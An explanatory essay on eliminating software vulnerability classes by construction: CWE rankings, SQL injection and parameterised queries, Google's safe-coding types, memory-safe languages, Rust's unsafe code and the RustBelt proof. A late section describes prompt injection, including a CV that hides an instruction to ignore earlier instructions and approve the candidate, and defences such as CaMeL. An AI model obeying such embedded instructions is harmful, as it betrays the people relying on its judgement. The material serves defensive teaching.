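# Closing whole classes of software vulnerability by construction, and what this shows about superhuman attackers

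## What it means to close a class, and how to check the claim

Most software security work involves finding and fixing flaws before attackers use them. This work has no natural end, because large programs contain many flaws and new code adds more. A smaller part of the field tries to make an entire kind of flaw impossible. The best-known attempts are: parameterised queries, which keep user input separate from database commands; memory-safe languages, which rule out stray reads and writes of memory; CHERI, a processor design that attaches bounds and permissions to every pointer; and seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof that it behaves only as its specification allows. Supporters of each claim that it makes some kind of attack impossible, which can be true even when the claim covers less than a listener assumes.

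A bug is a mistake that makes a program behave in a way its makers didn't intend. A bug is a vulnerability if somebody can use it to break a security rule, for instance to read another customer's data. An exploit is an input that uses a vulnerability to break such a rule, or a program that produces that input. A vulnerability class is a set of vulnerabilities that share one cause, such as writing past the end of a buffer (a block of memory that holds data).

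Researchers understand fairly well why the same causes keep producing flaws. In *Safe Coding*, a Google engineering report, Kern (2025) traces many of the worst classes to operations that are safe only under a condition the programmer must guarantee. For example, reading element i of an array is safe only if i lies within the array. In a large program, code in a distant module may decide whether that condition holds, and no single developer can keep all such conditions in mind, so the mistakes recur. In *What is a Secure Programming Language?*, Cifuentes and Bierman (2019) counted 5,899 buffer errors among the vulnerabilities listed in a US government database for 2013 to 2017, some thirty years after the Morris worm of 1988 spread through an error of the same kind.

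### Counting flaws: CVE, CWE and the Top 25

A publicly disclosed vulnerability normally gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, which consists of an identifier and a description. Hundreds of organisations, many of them software vendors, publish these records. The US non-profit MITRE runs a separate catalogue of causes, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* (2026) explains that the CVE record identifies where a problem appeared, and the CWE entry helps to explain what allowed it. CWE held 956 weaknesses at its release of 28 October 2026, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Some are very abstract, and others are specific to a single technology. A vulnerability class may match one entry, as SQL injection does, or span many.

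Every year MITRE ranks the 25 "most dangerous" weaknesses. For the 2025 list its staff used 39,080 CVE records from June 2024 to June 2025, and MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) gives the formula:

score = 100 × F × V

F = (n − n_min) / (n_max − n_min)

V = (c − c_min) / (c_max − c_min)

Here n is the number of records that name the weakness as a cause, and c is the average severity of those records on CVSS, a standard scale that runs to 10. The minima and maxima come from the whole dataset. In an invented example, counts run from 1 to 5,001 and severities from 2 to 10. A weakness with 1,001 records and an average severity of 8 scores 100 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 15. One with 2,001 records and an average severity of 6 scores 100 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20, so it ranks higher. The rarest weakness always scores zero, however severe it is, because its count is the minimum.

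A high rank therefore means that people reported a weakness often and rated it as serious. Whether attackers use it is another matter. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), and MITRE applies the same formula to the entries there. The two orders differ a good deal, as figures from MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) and MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* show:

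| Weakness | Rank in the Top 25 | Records in KEV | Rank in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 2 | 4 | outside the top ten |
| Missing authorization | 4 | 0 | outside the top ten |
| Use after free | 7 | 14 | 2 |
| Operating-system command injection | 9 | 20 | 1 |
| Missing authentication for a critical function | 21 | 11 | 4 |

The KEV order has problems too. It is based on only 182 records, and MITRE warns that defenders may not notice some kinds of exploitation, including attacks on authorization. That could partly explain the zero in the table.

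Ranks also move for reasons unrelated to software. In 2025 MITRE stopped merging specific entries into their more general parents. One parent, CWE-269, had 219 records instead of the 633 it would have had under the old method, and it fell off the list, as MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) explains. Memory-safety flaws, which an engineer would call one class or perhaps two, occupy at least six places in the same Top 25. Search effort also affects ranks. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) reports more than 67,000 new records in 2026 by 18 September, a total to which AI models that discover vulnerabilities have contributed. Many flaws in cloud software never get a record because the operator just updates the service, as Cifuentes and Bierman point out.

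The list's worst gap for judging a defence is that it has no denominator. SQL injection ranks second across all reported software, including programs that used no defence against it, so its rank is not evidence that the defence fails where people use it.

Repairing flaws one by one has not exhausted the classes. A CISA review of August 2026 found that 41.5% of KEV entries belong to weaknesses that have been in the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019, according to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026). The agency argues for eliminating whole classes on the grounds that this also removes undiscovered bugs.

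### One array write, three responses

Consider a server written in C that passes two numbers from a network message to this function:

```c
void record_score(long slot, long value) {
    long scores[16] = {0};
    scores[slot] = value;
    report(scores);
}
```

The valid slots are 0 to 15. C does not check the slot number, so a message with slot 20 makes the processor write beyond the array. On common machines, the function's return address, where the processor continues when the function ends, is stored not far above the array in memory. An attacker who finds the right slot can overwrite it with an address they choose and take over the server. The missing check is the bug, and it is a vulnerability because a stranger can reach it over the network. The message that overwrites the return address is the exploit.

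The easiest response is to patch the instance. The programmer adds `if (slot < 0 || slot >= 16) return;` above the write, which repairs this function but no others. Programmers also get such checks wrong in ways that are hard to see. Kern gives a C function that adds two non-negative numbers, tests that the sum is neither negative nor too large, and only then reads an array. But the C standard leaves signed overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume that the sum never wraps round to a negative value. With optimisation on, gcc 14.2 deletes the test for negatives. If the caller passes the largest integer and 2, the compiled program reads far outside the array.

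A mitigation leaves the flaw in place and makes it harder to exploit. With a stack canary, for example, the compiler places a secret random number between a function's arrays and its return address, and the program aborts if that number has changed by the time the function ends. This catches an overlong copy that overwrites everything between the array and the return address. It does not catch the write above, because an attacker who chooses the slot can skip the canary. With address randomisation, the operating system loads code and data at different addresses on each run, so an attacker may be able to overwrite the return address without knowing what to write there. They can still guess, or use a second bug to leak an address. Mitigations like these can be worth having, but how well they work depends on the attacker's skill, patience and luck.

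Closing a class by construction means using the language, the interface, the hardware or a proof to make the flaw impossible to express or execute, provided that stated assumptions hold. For the array, this takes a mandatory bounds check. A C array does not carry its own length, so a language that closes the class has to store a length with every array and allow an indexed write only if the index is below that length, stopping otherwise. Java, Go and Rust all do this. In a simplified Rust array that Kern describes, the index type has no negative values, and the pointer to the data is private, so ordinary code elsewhere cannot free or redirect it. The checks often slow a program negligibly, since compilers can drop those they can prove redundant.

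The attacker can still send slot 20. The program then aborts, raises an error that other code can catch, or returns an error value, depending on the language and the programmer's choice. If it aborts, the attacker can crash the server, which may be a real problem but does not give the attacker control of the machine.

### The form of the guarantee

Claims of this kind have a common shape: if assumptions A hold, then no input makes a system in scope S violate property P. In symbols,

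A ⇒ for every s in S and every input x: P(s, x)

where P(s, x) means that P holds when system s runs on input x. For the bounds check, P is "no indexed write lands outside its array". S is the code that uses checked indexing, which excludes any C library the program calls. A includes a compiler that really emits the check, a stored length that is correct, and memory that keeps what the program put there.

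The statement covers every input, so it covers attacks nobody has thought of. The proof has two cases. If the slot is below the length, the write lands inside the array; otherwise, no write happens. Every possible number falls into one of these cases. Testing gives no comparable guarantee. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs, supports a claim of safety only if the program in use never reaches a state that the fuzzer missed. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, a paper on what security proofs are worth, judge the chance of meeting that condition vanishingly small for any non-trivial program.

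It also follows that the attacker's intelligence does not appear in the formula, because the attacker contributes only x and the claim holds for every x, whether a genius or a random number generator produced it. The formula can include a list of the attacker's powers. Murray and van Oorschot separate three things people mean by "secure": that a system withstands the attacks made on it over some period, all possible attacks, or all attacks open to an attacker with specified powers of computation and observation. A proof addresses the third meaning, but laypeople tend to assume the second. For example, a proof that leaves out time does not cover an attacker who can measure it.

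An intelligent attacker therefore has to target the other parts of the claim. It can find an assumption in A that is false. Many proofs assume that a memory cell changes only when the program writes to it, but row-hammer attacks change cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours. It can also look for code outside S, such as the C library. Or it can get what it wants without violating P. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of C code that checks an index before reading an array. Many modern processors fetch the out-of-bounds element before the check has finished. They then discard the result, but a trace remains in the cache, and the Spectre attack recovers secrets from such traces. P still holds, because the program's defined behaviour includes no read outside the array.

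None of this refutes a proof, which is still true of its model, but it does show defenders where to look. Herley and van Oorschot, quoted by Murray and van Oorschot, argue that a formal guarantee is valuable because it "concentrates [remaining] doubt on the assumptions".

People disagree about how reassuring that is. One view is that a sufficiently superhuman attacker always finds another way in, because real systems rest on more assumptions than anybody has written down, S never includes the whole machine or the people who run it, and every P leaves out something worth stealing. The opposing view is that some attack spaces can be closed. If the assumptions are few and true, the scope covers everything the attacker can reach, and the property is the one the owner cares about, then no other way in exists and extra intelligence doesn't help. Both sides can accept the formula but disagree about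 how often A, S and P can be made good enough in systems that people actually use. The history of existing defences is evidence on that question.

### Five checks

A reader who meets the claim that some class is closed can put it through the following.

1. State P, S and A in full sentences. Vague claims often fail here. "Memory-safe", for instance, may cover accesses outside an object's bounds (spatial safety) and leave out accesses after the program has freed the object (temporal safety). The trusted computing base belongs under A: all the code and hardware that must be correct for the guarantee to hold.

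2. Find out whether the mechanism is enforced or merely available. C++ offers a checked way to index a vector and, next to it, a shorter unchecked one, and programmers use both. Rust refuses risky operations outside blocks marked `unsafe`, and a library can forbid those blocks altogether. Kern describes builds that fail when code calls a risky operation without expert approval. He adds that his approach protects well-meaning developers from mistakes and gives no assurance against a developer who is malicious.

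3. Count what people still find, and sort it. A flaw that turns up after closure means that an assumption was false, that the code lay outside S, that the attack did not violate P, or that somebody built the mechanism wrongly. The last of these is the most damaging to the claim. Raw totals and ranks are poor material for this check. Vulnerability density, the number of known vulnerabilities per million lines of code, is better, and better still if it separates code inside the scope from code outside it.

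4. Ask whether anyone capable has tried to break it. A clean record is weak evidence for a product that no skilled attacker has had reason to study. It is worth much more if researchers had the source code, time and a reward for success. A record that predates AI-driven search also needs a second look.

5. See what attackers do instead. A bounds check does nothing about a missing permission check, which is a logic flaw: the code does exactly what its author wrote, and the policy required something else. If attackers can switch to a route that is just as cheap, the class may be closed and the owner of the server hardly better off.

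## SQL injection and parameterised queries

Most applications that keep records use a language called SQL to send commands to a database. A command often contains something a visitor typed, such as a name or an order number. In an SQL injection attack, the visitor types text that the database then runs as part of the command. Cifuentes and Bierman date the first published descriptions to 1998. The standard defence is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's data separately.

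### One login, two queries

Suppose a website checks a login by looking for a user whose name and password hash both match. (A hash is a scrambled form of the password, which the site stores in place of the password itself.) The programmer builds the query by joining strings:

```python
query = ("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name +
         "' AND hash = '" + hash + "'")
db.execute(query)
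```

When Alice logs in, the database receives this text:

```sql
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' AND hash = '9f2c'
```

Before running the query, the database parses its text to identify which words are commands, which are column names, and where each quoted value begins and ends. Here the condition has two parts joined by AND, so a row must match both the name and the hash.

An attacker who doesn't know Alice's password types `alice' --` into the name field. The text is now:

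```sql
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' --' AND hash = '77b0'
```

The attacker's quotation mark ends the name. Two dashes begin a comment in SQL, so the database ignores the rest of the line, including the hash check. The database returns Alice's id, and the site logs the attacker in.

The database worked correctly throughout. It received a single string, and as Kern points out, a string contains no record of how the program assembled it. The database therefore parsed the attacker's quotation mark the same way it would parse one written by the programmer.

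A programmer can try to fix this by escaping the input, which means rewriting special characters so that the database reads them as ordinary text. SQL represents a quotation mark inside a quoted value as two in a row, so an escaping function would double the attacker's mark. This stops the attack above, but it doesn't protect a query that ends in `WHERE id = ` followed by a number, because the attacker doesn't need a quotation mark to add SQL there. The programmer also has to escape input every time it goes into a query, following exactly the rules that the database applies.

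The parameterised version looks like this:

```python
db.execute("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND hash = ?",
           (name, hash))
```

With true binding, the following happens:

1. The program passes the template and the two values to the driver, the library that carries commands from a program to a database.
2. The driver sends the template. The database parses it into a condition with two halves, each of which compares a column with an empty slot.
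3. The driver sends the values in a separate message, with the length of each.
4. The database puts the values into the slots and runs the query.

If the attacker types `alice' --` again, the database looks for a user whose name consists of those nine characters. It finds none, so the login fails.

Write v for the visitor's text, a and b for the programmer's strings on either side of it, and t for a template. Then:

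joined: structure = parse(a + v + b)

bound: structure = parse(t)

The structure of the joined query depends on v because the database parses v as part of the query. With the bound query, the database finishes parsing before it receives v, so no choice of v can change the structure.

In the general formula, the property P is "no bound value changes the structure of the query". The scope S is queries whose template contains no outside input, and the main assumption in A is that the driver and the database keep template and values apart. P is narrow, so a correctly bound query that fetches order 1042 for anyone who asks still needs a permission check.

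### Where a placeholder cannot go

A placeholder can stand only for a value. A program cannot bind table names, column names or keywords, because they are part of the query's structure. For example, a shop might let visitors choose how to sort its items. If the programmer writes `ORDER BY ?` and binds the word "price", the database typically sorts by that text, which is the same for every row, so the items appear in no useful order. The programmer may then be tempted to join the visitor's choice into the query, which would reintroduce the vulnerability.

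The safe repair uses the visitor's text only to choose among strings that the programmer wrote:

```python
orders = {"price": "price ASC", "newest": "created DESC"}
query = "SELECT id, title FROM items ORDER BY " + orders[choice]
```

Whatever the visitor sends, the query ends in one of two known phrases, or the lookup fails with an error.

Injection can also happen inside the database, even when the application binds every argument correctly. A stored procedure is code kept in the database that applications call by name, and it can join an argument into a new SQL string and execute it. Somebody who reviews only the application will not see the flaw. A similar flaw arises when an application stores a visitor's text safely and a reporting job later joins that text into a query.

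Libraries that write the SQL for the programmer remove many chances to introduce an injection vulnerability. Microsoft's LINQ, which dates from 2007, lets programmers write queries in their usual programming language, and Cifuentes and Bierman explain that it passes all data to the database as parameters. But such libraries commonly include a function that accepts raw SQL, for queries the library cannot express. Programmers then wrap that function in helpers. In Kern's example, the helper `getWidgetsBy` takes a search condition written in SQL and joins it into a query. Searching the code for raw queries finds only the line in the helper, but the mistake could be in any code that calls it.

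The last gap is hard to see from the application's code. Some drivers accept placeholders but only imitate binding by escaping the values and writing them into the query text, so the guarantee again depends on correct escaping. *SQL Injection Isn't Dead* (Gerste, 2025), a set of conference slides, shows a Go program that passes a user's id as a parameter, but the driver sends the server one plain query with the id in quotation marks. A vendor's statement that its product "uses parameterised queries" could refer to real or imitated binding.

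### Faults in the layer beneath

Escaping did fail in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database. According to PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025), four of the database's quoting functions could fail to neutralise quotation syntax in text that was invalid in its character encoding. An attacker could inject SQL if an application used the result to build input for `psql`, PostgreSQL's interactive command-line program. Some command-line utilities had a similar flaw under particular combinations of East Asian encodings. The project rated the severity 8.1 out of 10, with high attack complexity, and published fixes for all five supported versions on 13 February 2025.

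The flaw in these quoting functions suggests that escaping is less safe than separating data from code, even when experts write the escaping. The people who wrote the functions also wrote the database that reads their output, yet the functions and the database handled some inputs inconsistently. True binding doesn't need quoting functions, so the flaw isn't evidence against parameterised queries.

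Gerste, a researcher at the security company Sonar, found a flaw that does affect bound values. He first presented it in August 2024 in the DEF CON talk *SQL Injection Isn't Dead*. He targeted the wire protocol, the format in which a driver and a database exchange messages. In PostgreSQL's protocol, a message begins with one byte for its type and four bytes for its length, followed by its contents. The server reads as many bytes as the length states and treats the next byte as the start of a new message.

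Four bytes can hold numbers up to 2³² − 1, so the largest length is about four gigabytes. The faulty drivers did not check for larger messages and kept only the part of the number that fitted:

stored length = true length mod 2³²

A message of 2³² + 100 bytes is therefore sent with a stated length of 100 bytes. The server reads 100 bytes and treats the remaining four gigabytes as further messages. The attacker supplied most of those bytes and can include a complete SQL command among them.

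With true binding, this attack leaves the template's structure intact. The attacker adds another query instead of changing the programmer's, so P holds as stated but doesn't protect the database. Protection also depends on the driver correctly marking where each message ends, and here it does not.

Gerste examined thirteen PostgreSQL libraries in four language families. Eleven had the fault, and he judged five exploitable, four for Go and one for .NET. This is partly because some languages limit the size of a value. Java, for example, limits a string to 2³¹ − 1 characters. Of five libraries for MongoDB, a database that does not use SQL, only the one for Rust was exploitable. RustSec's *Binary Protocol Misinterpretation caused by Truncating or Overflowing Casts* records the same kind of fault in SQLx, a Rust database library, with a fix in version 0.8.1. Rust's memory safety does not prevent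 this fault, because cutting a number down to 32 bits breaks none of the language's memory rules.

An attacker has to send more than four gigabytes, and many web servers refuse requests of that size. Gerste found that some servers have no size limit by default, and that others check the size before they decompress the request. His real-world example was Harbor, which organisations use to store packaged software. An attacker without an account could exploit Harbor in its default configuration until the project updated its driver.

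The maintainers of the Go library pgx fixed the flaw within about a month of Gerste's report, and the maintainers of the .NET library Npgsql fixed it in about three months. Gerste's slides from February 2025 list no fixed version for the other three Go libraries.

Parameterised queries can still fail if the database driver has a fault, so anyone assessing a product should ask which driver and version it uses. But one length check in the driver repairs such a fault in every application that installs the update, whereas SQL injection caused by joining strings has to be repaired separately in each application.

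### Two decades of an optional remedy

MySQL, another widely used database, introduced prepared statements, its form of parameterised query, in 2004. By 2007 security specialists were calling SQL injection an "unforgivable" vulnerability. The US agencies CISA and the FBI issued *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), the alert that gives both dates, because the vulnerability was still common in commercial software.

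SecurityWeek's *US Government Urges Software Makers to Eliminate SQL Injection Vulnerabilities* traces the government's appeal to a 2023 attack on MOVEit Transfer, a file-transfer product from Progress Software. Attackers used SQL injection flaws in the product and, according to the agencies, affected thousands of organisations. MySQL had introduced a remedy, parameterised queries, nineteen years earlier. Customers could not apply it themselves because the queries were in the vendor's code.

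SQL injection has remained prominent in vulnerability statistics since then. It rose from third place in MITRE's Top 25 in 2024 to second in 2025. In July 2026, GCVE's public vulnerability database held 28,890 records filed under this weakness across all years (*CWE-89*).

Like the Top 25 ranks, this total has no denominator, and few records state whether the faulty query used binding. The total also depends on who is looking for flaws. An analysis by Jerry Gamblin, reported by the technology news site The Stack, found that Patchstack alone assigned 7,007 CVE identifiers of all types in 2025. Patchstack specialises in the security of plugins for WordPress, a system for running websites, and it assigned far more identifiers than Microsoft or Google. MITRE (2025) suggests that some weaknesses rank high in the Top 25 but low among known attacks partly because code-scanning tools find certain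 flaws easily.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a rather different picture in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. He writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and that a decade of breaches then led to better defaults, so the flaw is now rare in websites. He gives no figures, but this could be true even though SQL injection ranks second in the Top 25, if most sites run on frameworks that bind values by default while many plugins and older products do not. Nobody has published the number of SQL injection flaws per thousand queries, with bound and joined queries counted separately, which would settle the matter.

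SQL injection vulnerabilities kept appearing after parameterised queries became available, and a simple calculation suggests why. An attacker needs only one query in which the values are not bound correctly. Suppose a product contains 1,000 queries that use visitors' input, and its programmers bind the values correctly 99.5% of the time, independently for each query. The chance that all 1,000 are correct is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If training raises the rate to 99.9%, the chance is still only about 37%.

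Training and review reduce mistakes, but some will remain in any large product if each programmer must remember to use the remedy. CISA and the FBI drew much the same conclusion and asked manufacturers to enforce parameterised queries across their applications, through libraries that make the safe way the default and checks on each proposed code change. They advised against relying on sanitising input, which they called brittle and hard to enforce at scale.

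### What happens when the compiler refuses

Google took enforcement further. In the approach that Kern calls Safe Coding, the database library does not accept an ordinary string as a query. It accepts only a special type, `TrustedSqlString`, and a program can create a value of that type only from constants, meaning text that stands in the program's own source code. In simplified form:

```go
q.Append("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ")  // compiles
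q.Append("?")                                   // compiles
q.Append(name)                                  // does not compile
```

The Go library gets this behaviour by having `Append` take a string type that is private to the library. Go converts a string literal to that type automatically, but a string variable needs an explicit conversion, which code outside the library cannot write because it cannot name the type. For Java, Google uses an extra check during compilation.

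A short induction shows that this works. A new `TrustedSqlString` contains only constants, and appending another constant keeps this true. Every value of the type therefore consists entirely of text from the source code, and a visitor's input can enter the query only as a bound value. The compiler can check this without understanding SQL.

The rule also covers some of the gaps that binding leaves. A programmer can still let visitors choose a sort order by appending one constant or another. The helper `getWidgetsBy` would have to take a `TrustedSqlString` as its search condition, so careless calls would fail to compile. Google's build checks stop programmers from calling the original database functions instead.

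The type also doesn't prevent injection when a query made entirely of constants calls a stored procedure that joins strings, or when a driver miscounts the length of a message. Kern describes how a programmer could get round the type itself by looking up each character of a visitor's text in a table of one-letter constants and appending them one by one. This code compiles and makes injection possible again. He reports that this has not been a significant problem at Google, because such code is "sufficiently obviously inappropriate" that a trusted developer is unlikely to write it. In Java, a program can also use reflection, a feature for inspecting and changing objects while the program runs, to alter the private contents of a supposedly trusted string.

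These interfaces have worked much better than the optional remedy. Google has had no reported SQL injection vulnerability for more than a decade in the hundreds of applications that use them.

Google also used the approach against cross-site scripting, which ranks first in the Top 25. In this attack, a site includes an attacker's text in a page, and another visitor's browser runs it as a script with that visitor's access to the site. A browser receives a page with the data already in it, so it can't parse the template first, as a database can. Google's frameworks therefore use templates that escape every value automatically. They also enforce Trusted Types, a browser interface that rejects ordinary strings where the browser would interpret them as code. Hundreds of complex applications built this way have together averaged less than one report of cross-site scripting a year. Google Photos,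 which used the frameworks from the start, has had no such reports.

Kern works for Google. The figures count reported flaws, so they leave out any that remain undiscovered. Still, Google's web applications are obvious targets, and the figures cover a defined set of them.

It is less clear whether other organisations can copy the result. Google has specialists who maintain the libraries and checks for thousands of developers, and it can enforce those checks by making builds fail across the company. Kern suggests that in smaller code repositories, a simple text search for forbidden calls before each change is merged can be enough. A firm that depends on dozens of plugins written by outside developers cannot impose such checks on those developers.

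### Prompt injection: no placeholder to bind

A large language model is an AI system that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of one. Applications give it a prompt, which often combines the developer's instructions with material from elsewhere, such as a web page or an email. In prompt injection, the outside material contains text that the model follows as an instruction. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV to ignore the earlier instructions and approve the candidate for an interview.

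Prompt injection resembles the login attack, since in both cases a program joins trusted and untrusted text into one string. David C warns security professionals against taking the comparison further. A database has separate operations for parsing a command and for reading a value, so a protocol can deliver the two separately. He finds no such division inside current language models, which only predict the next token from the sequence so far. He concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

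Developers can partly protect models by training them to prioritise instructions over anything in the data, marking the untrusted part of the prompt, or trying to detect attacks. Marking is similar to escaping but less reliable, because a database follows fixed rules about quotation marks, while a model has only learned a tendency to respect the marks. Lists of forbidden phrases work poorly because an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways. In terms of the formula, these measures can lower the share of inputs x that succeed, but they do not guarantee that every x fails.

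David C would rather treat the model as a confused deputy, a privileged component that someone without its privileges can trick into misusing them. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises developers to assume that the trick will sometimes work and to limit the damage with ordinary code outside the model. He passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A model that reads email from strangers would then have no access to tools that a stranger may not use.

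He recommends CaMeL, one of the first major designs of this kind, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025. CaMeL uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a small program that sets which tools to call and in what order. The other extracts data from the untrusted text but cannot call tools. A conventional interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before each tool call.

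The user's request serves as the template here, because the plan is made before the attacker's text arrives. If a user asks an assistant to send a report to the address in a colleague's email, hidden text in that email cannot add a step that deletes files. It can still supply a false address, just as a visitor can type a false name into a parameterised query, and whether the report is sent there depends on the policy. The design is less suited to tasks where the plan has to depend on untrusted text, such as when the user asks the assistant to do whatever the email requests.

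CaMeL would offer the recruiter little protection. It would stop the CV from making the system send messages or open other files, but the model that scores the candidate would still read the hidden line in the CV, which could change the score.

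## Memory-safe languages

Google could prevent SQL injection with a library because a program sends queries to its database in relatively few places. Nearly every line of a program reads or writes memory, so the equivalent defence has to be part of the language. A memory-safe language guarantees two properties that C and C++ do not: spatial safety (no access outside an object's bounds) and temporal safety (no use of an object after the program frees its memory).

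### How a memory error gives an attacker control

The C function `record_score` breaks spatial safety because an attacker could use a large slot number to overwrite its return address. Similar attacks work on the heap, the area from which a program requests blocks of memory while it runs. The block after a buffer may contain a function pointer, the address of code that the program will call later. A message too long for the buffer can overwrite that pointer, and the program then jumps to an address the attacker chose.

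A use-after-free breaks temporal safety. Here is a short one in C:

```c
struct session { void (*on_close)(void); long id; };

struct session *s = malloc(sizeof *s);
s->on_close = log_out;
free(s);                    // the client disconnects
char *msg = malloc(16);     // often returns the same block
read_message(msg, 16);      // the attacker's bytes fill it
s->on_close();              // jumps to an address from the message
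```

1. The program frees the session, but `s` still holds the block's address.
2. The program requests 16 bytes for a message. The allocator, the library that hands out memory, often reuses a block of the same size that the program has just freed.
3. The attacker's message fills the block. On a 64-bit machine, its first eight bytes land where `on_close` used to be.
4. The program calls `s->on_close` and jumps to the attacker's address.

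Modern systems usually prevent data from running as code, so the attacker can't simply make the program jump to code in the message. But they can make it jump to useful instructions it already contains.

In real programs, the free and the later use are rarely within a few lines of each other. Red Hat's *Bug 2507088 (CVE-2026-64468)* (2026) describes a case in the C version of Binder, the Linux driver through which Android's processes exchange messages. One thread holds a lock while it looks up the process that should receive a message, but releases the lock before using the record for that process. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but another thread can free the record in between.

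### Bounds checks, ownership and borrowing

Rust is a language for the kind of low-level software that people used to write only in C or C++. It enforces spatial safety mostly with checks at run time:

```rust
fn record_score(slot: usize, value: i64) {
    let mut scores = [0i64; 16];
    scores[slot] = value;     // stops with an error unless slot < 16
    report(&scores);
}
```

This is the C function again, with almost the same text, but the index can't be negative and Rust adds the bounds check itself.

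For temporal safety, Rust relies mainly on rules that the compiler checks before the program ever runs. Every value has one owner, usually a variable. When the owner goes out of scope, the program frees the value. Passing the value to a function normally hands over ownership, and the old variable then becomes unusable:

```rust
let s = Box::new(Session { id: 7 });  // s owns a heap block
drop(s);                              // drop takes ownership and frees it
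println!("{}", s.id);                 // does not compile
```

Programs would be awkward to write if every use of a value transferred it, so Rust also lets code borrow a value through a reference, a pointer that the compiler tracks. A value may have any number of references that only read it, or a single reference that can change it, but not both at once. The reason for this rule is less obvious than the reason for ownership. Consider a growing list:

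```rust
let mut names = vec![String::from("alice")];
let first = &names[0];              // borrows from the list
names.push(String::from("bob"));    // does not compile
println!("{first}");
```

Adding a name may take more space than the list has reserved. The list then moves to a larger block and frees the old one, which would leave `first` pointing at freed memory. The equivalent C++ program compiles and may appear to work for years, because most additions don't move the list. The Rust compiler rejects the program because `push` needs a reference that can change the list while `first`, a read-only reference, is still in use. The compiler also works out each reference's lifetime, which is how long it stays in use, and rejects any reference that could outlive the value it points to.

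The borrowing rule also prevents data races, in which two threads access the same memory without coordination and at least one of them writes. *Safe Systems Programming in Rust* sums up the principle as a ban on changing shared state. Some data structures need to change shared state, and Rust provides library types for them. `Rc`, for example, counts the references to a value and frees it when the last one disappears.

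Java, Go and Python achieve temporal safety with a garbage collector, part of the language's runtime that frees an object only when the program can no longer reach it through any reference. Programmers don't call `free` themselves, so they can't call it too early. The collector uses extra memory and does work at times the programmer doesn't fully control, which suits web servers better than kernels or device drivers. The runtime belongs to the trusted computing base and often contains a good deal of C or C++. In Go, a data race on some built-in types can still corrupt memory. Memory safety also doesn't stop a program from doing something dangerous on purpose. In the Log4Shell flaw, for example, a Java logging library fetched and ran an attacker's code.

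### Unsafe code and where its errors surface

Rust's rules reject some programs that would have worked correctly, and a few of those are indispensable. The language therefore has `unsafe` blocks, which allow several additional operations. The most important are following a raw pointer, which carries no bounds or lifetime, and calling functions whose safety depends on conditions the compiler can't check. Rust's other checks still apply inside an `unsafe` block, including the bounds check on indexing an ordinary array.

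An operating system needs such operations. It controls devices by writing to particular addresses, allocates the memory that everything else uses, and calls existing C code. The Rust compiler's only information about that C code is what a programmer has declared. Vander Stoep (2025) writes in *Rust in Android* that simply banning unsafe code is therefore unworkable. Other low-level software has the same problem, and an AI model has found a memory flaw in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language.

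The usual practice is to wrap the unsafe operation in a function that is safe for anybody to call. A simplified array type might contain this method:

```rust
fn get(&self, i: usize) -> &T {
    assert!(i < self.len);
    unsafe { &*self.start.add(i) }
}
```

The check makes the raw access safe as long as `len` is correct. Now suppose that a colleague adds another method to the same type:

```rust
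fn grow(&mut self) { self.len += 1; }
```

The new method contains no unsafe code and compiles, but after a call to `grow`, `get` can read past the end of the array. The bad read happens in the `unsafe` block, and a reviewer who read only that block would have approved it. Reviewers have to read all the code that can change `len`, which is the whole module. Xu (2025) likewise argues in *A Trace-based Approach for Code Safety Analysis* that judging one function at a time is not enough.

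Xu also argues for the theorem that undefined behaviour originates only in unsafe code, which makes such review manageable. Undefined behaviour is the C and Rust term for operations after which a program may do anything. Its effects can still appear in safe code. If unsafe code frees an object that a safe reference still points to, the faulty read may happen in a safe function (*RustGo*, 2026). A crash in safe code therefore doesn't show that Rust's rules failed, and finding the cause requires tracing back to the nearest unsafe code that touched the same object.

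### What RustBelt proved

Rust's designers had good informal reasons to believe that its rules kept programs safe, but for years nobody had proved it. *RustBelt*, by Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, gave the first safety proof for a realistic subset of the language, with every step checked by computer.

The obvious method fails here. To prove a type system safe, researchers normally show that a program which obeys the typing rules can always take another step, and still obeys the rules afterwards. Unsafe code doesn't obey the rules to begin with. *Modular Formal Verification of Rust Programs with Unsafe Blocks* (2022) explains how RustBelt gets round this by asking how code behaves instead of how it is written:

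1. Give every type a meaning, in the form of a logical condition. For a reference, the condition says roughly that it points to live memory holding a valid value, and that nobody breaks the borrowing rule while it is in use.
2. Prove that each typing rule for safe code respects these meanings. This settles the matter for all safe code at once.
3. For each library with unsafe code inside, prove that its implementation satisfies the meaning of its public interface.

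If libraries L₁ to Lₙ have interfaces I₁ to Iₙ, the result has this form:

(every Lᵢ satisfies Iᵢ) and (the rest of the program is safe code that type-checks) ⇒ no undefined behaviour

The `get` and `grow` example fails at step 3 because no one can prove that `get` always returns a valid reference when the interface also includes `grow`.

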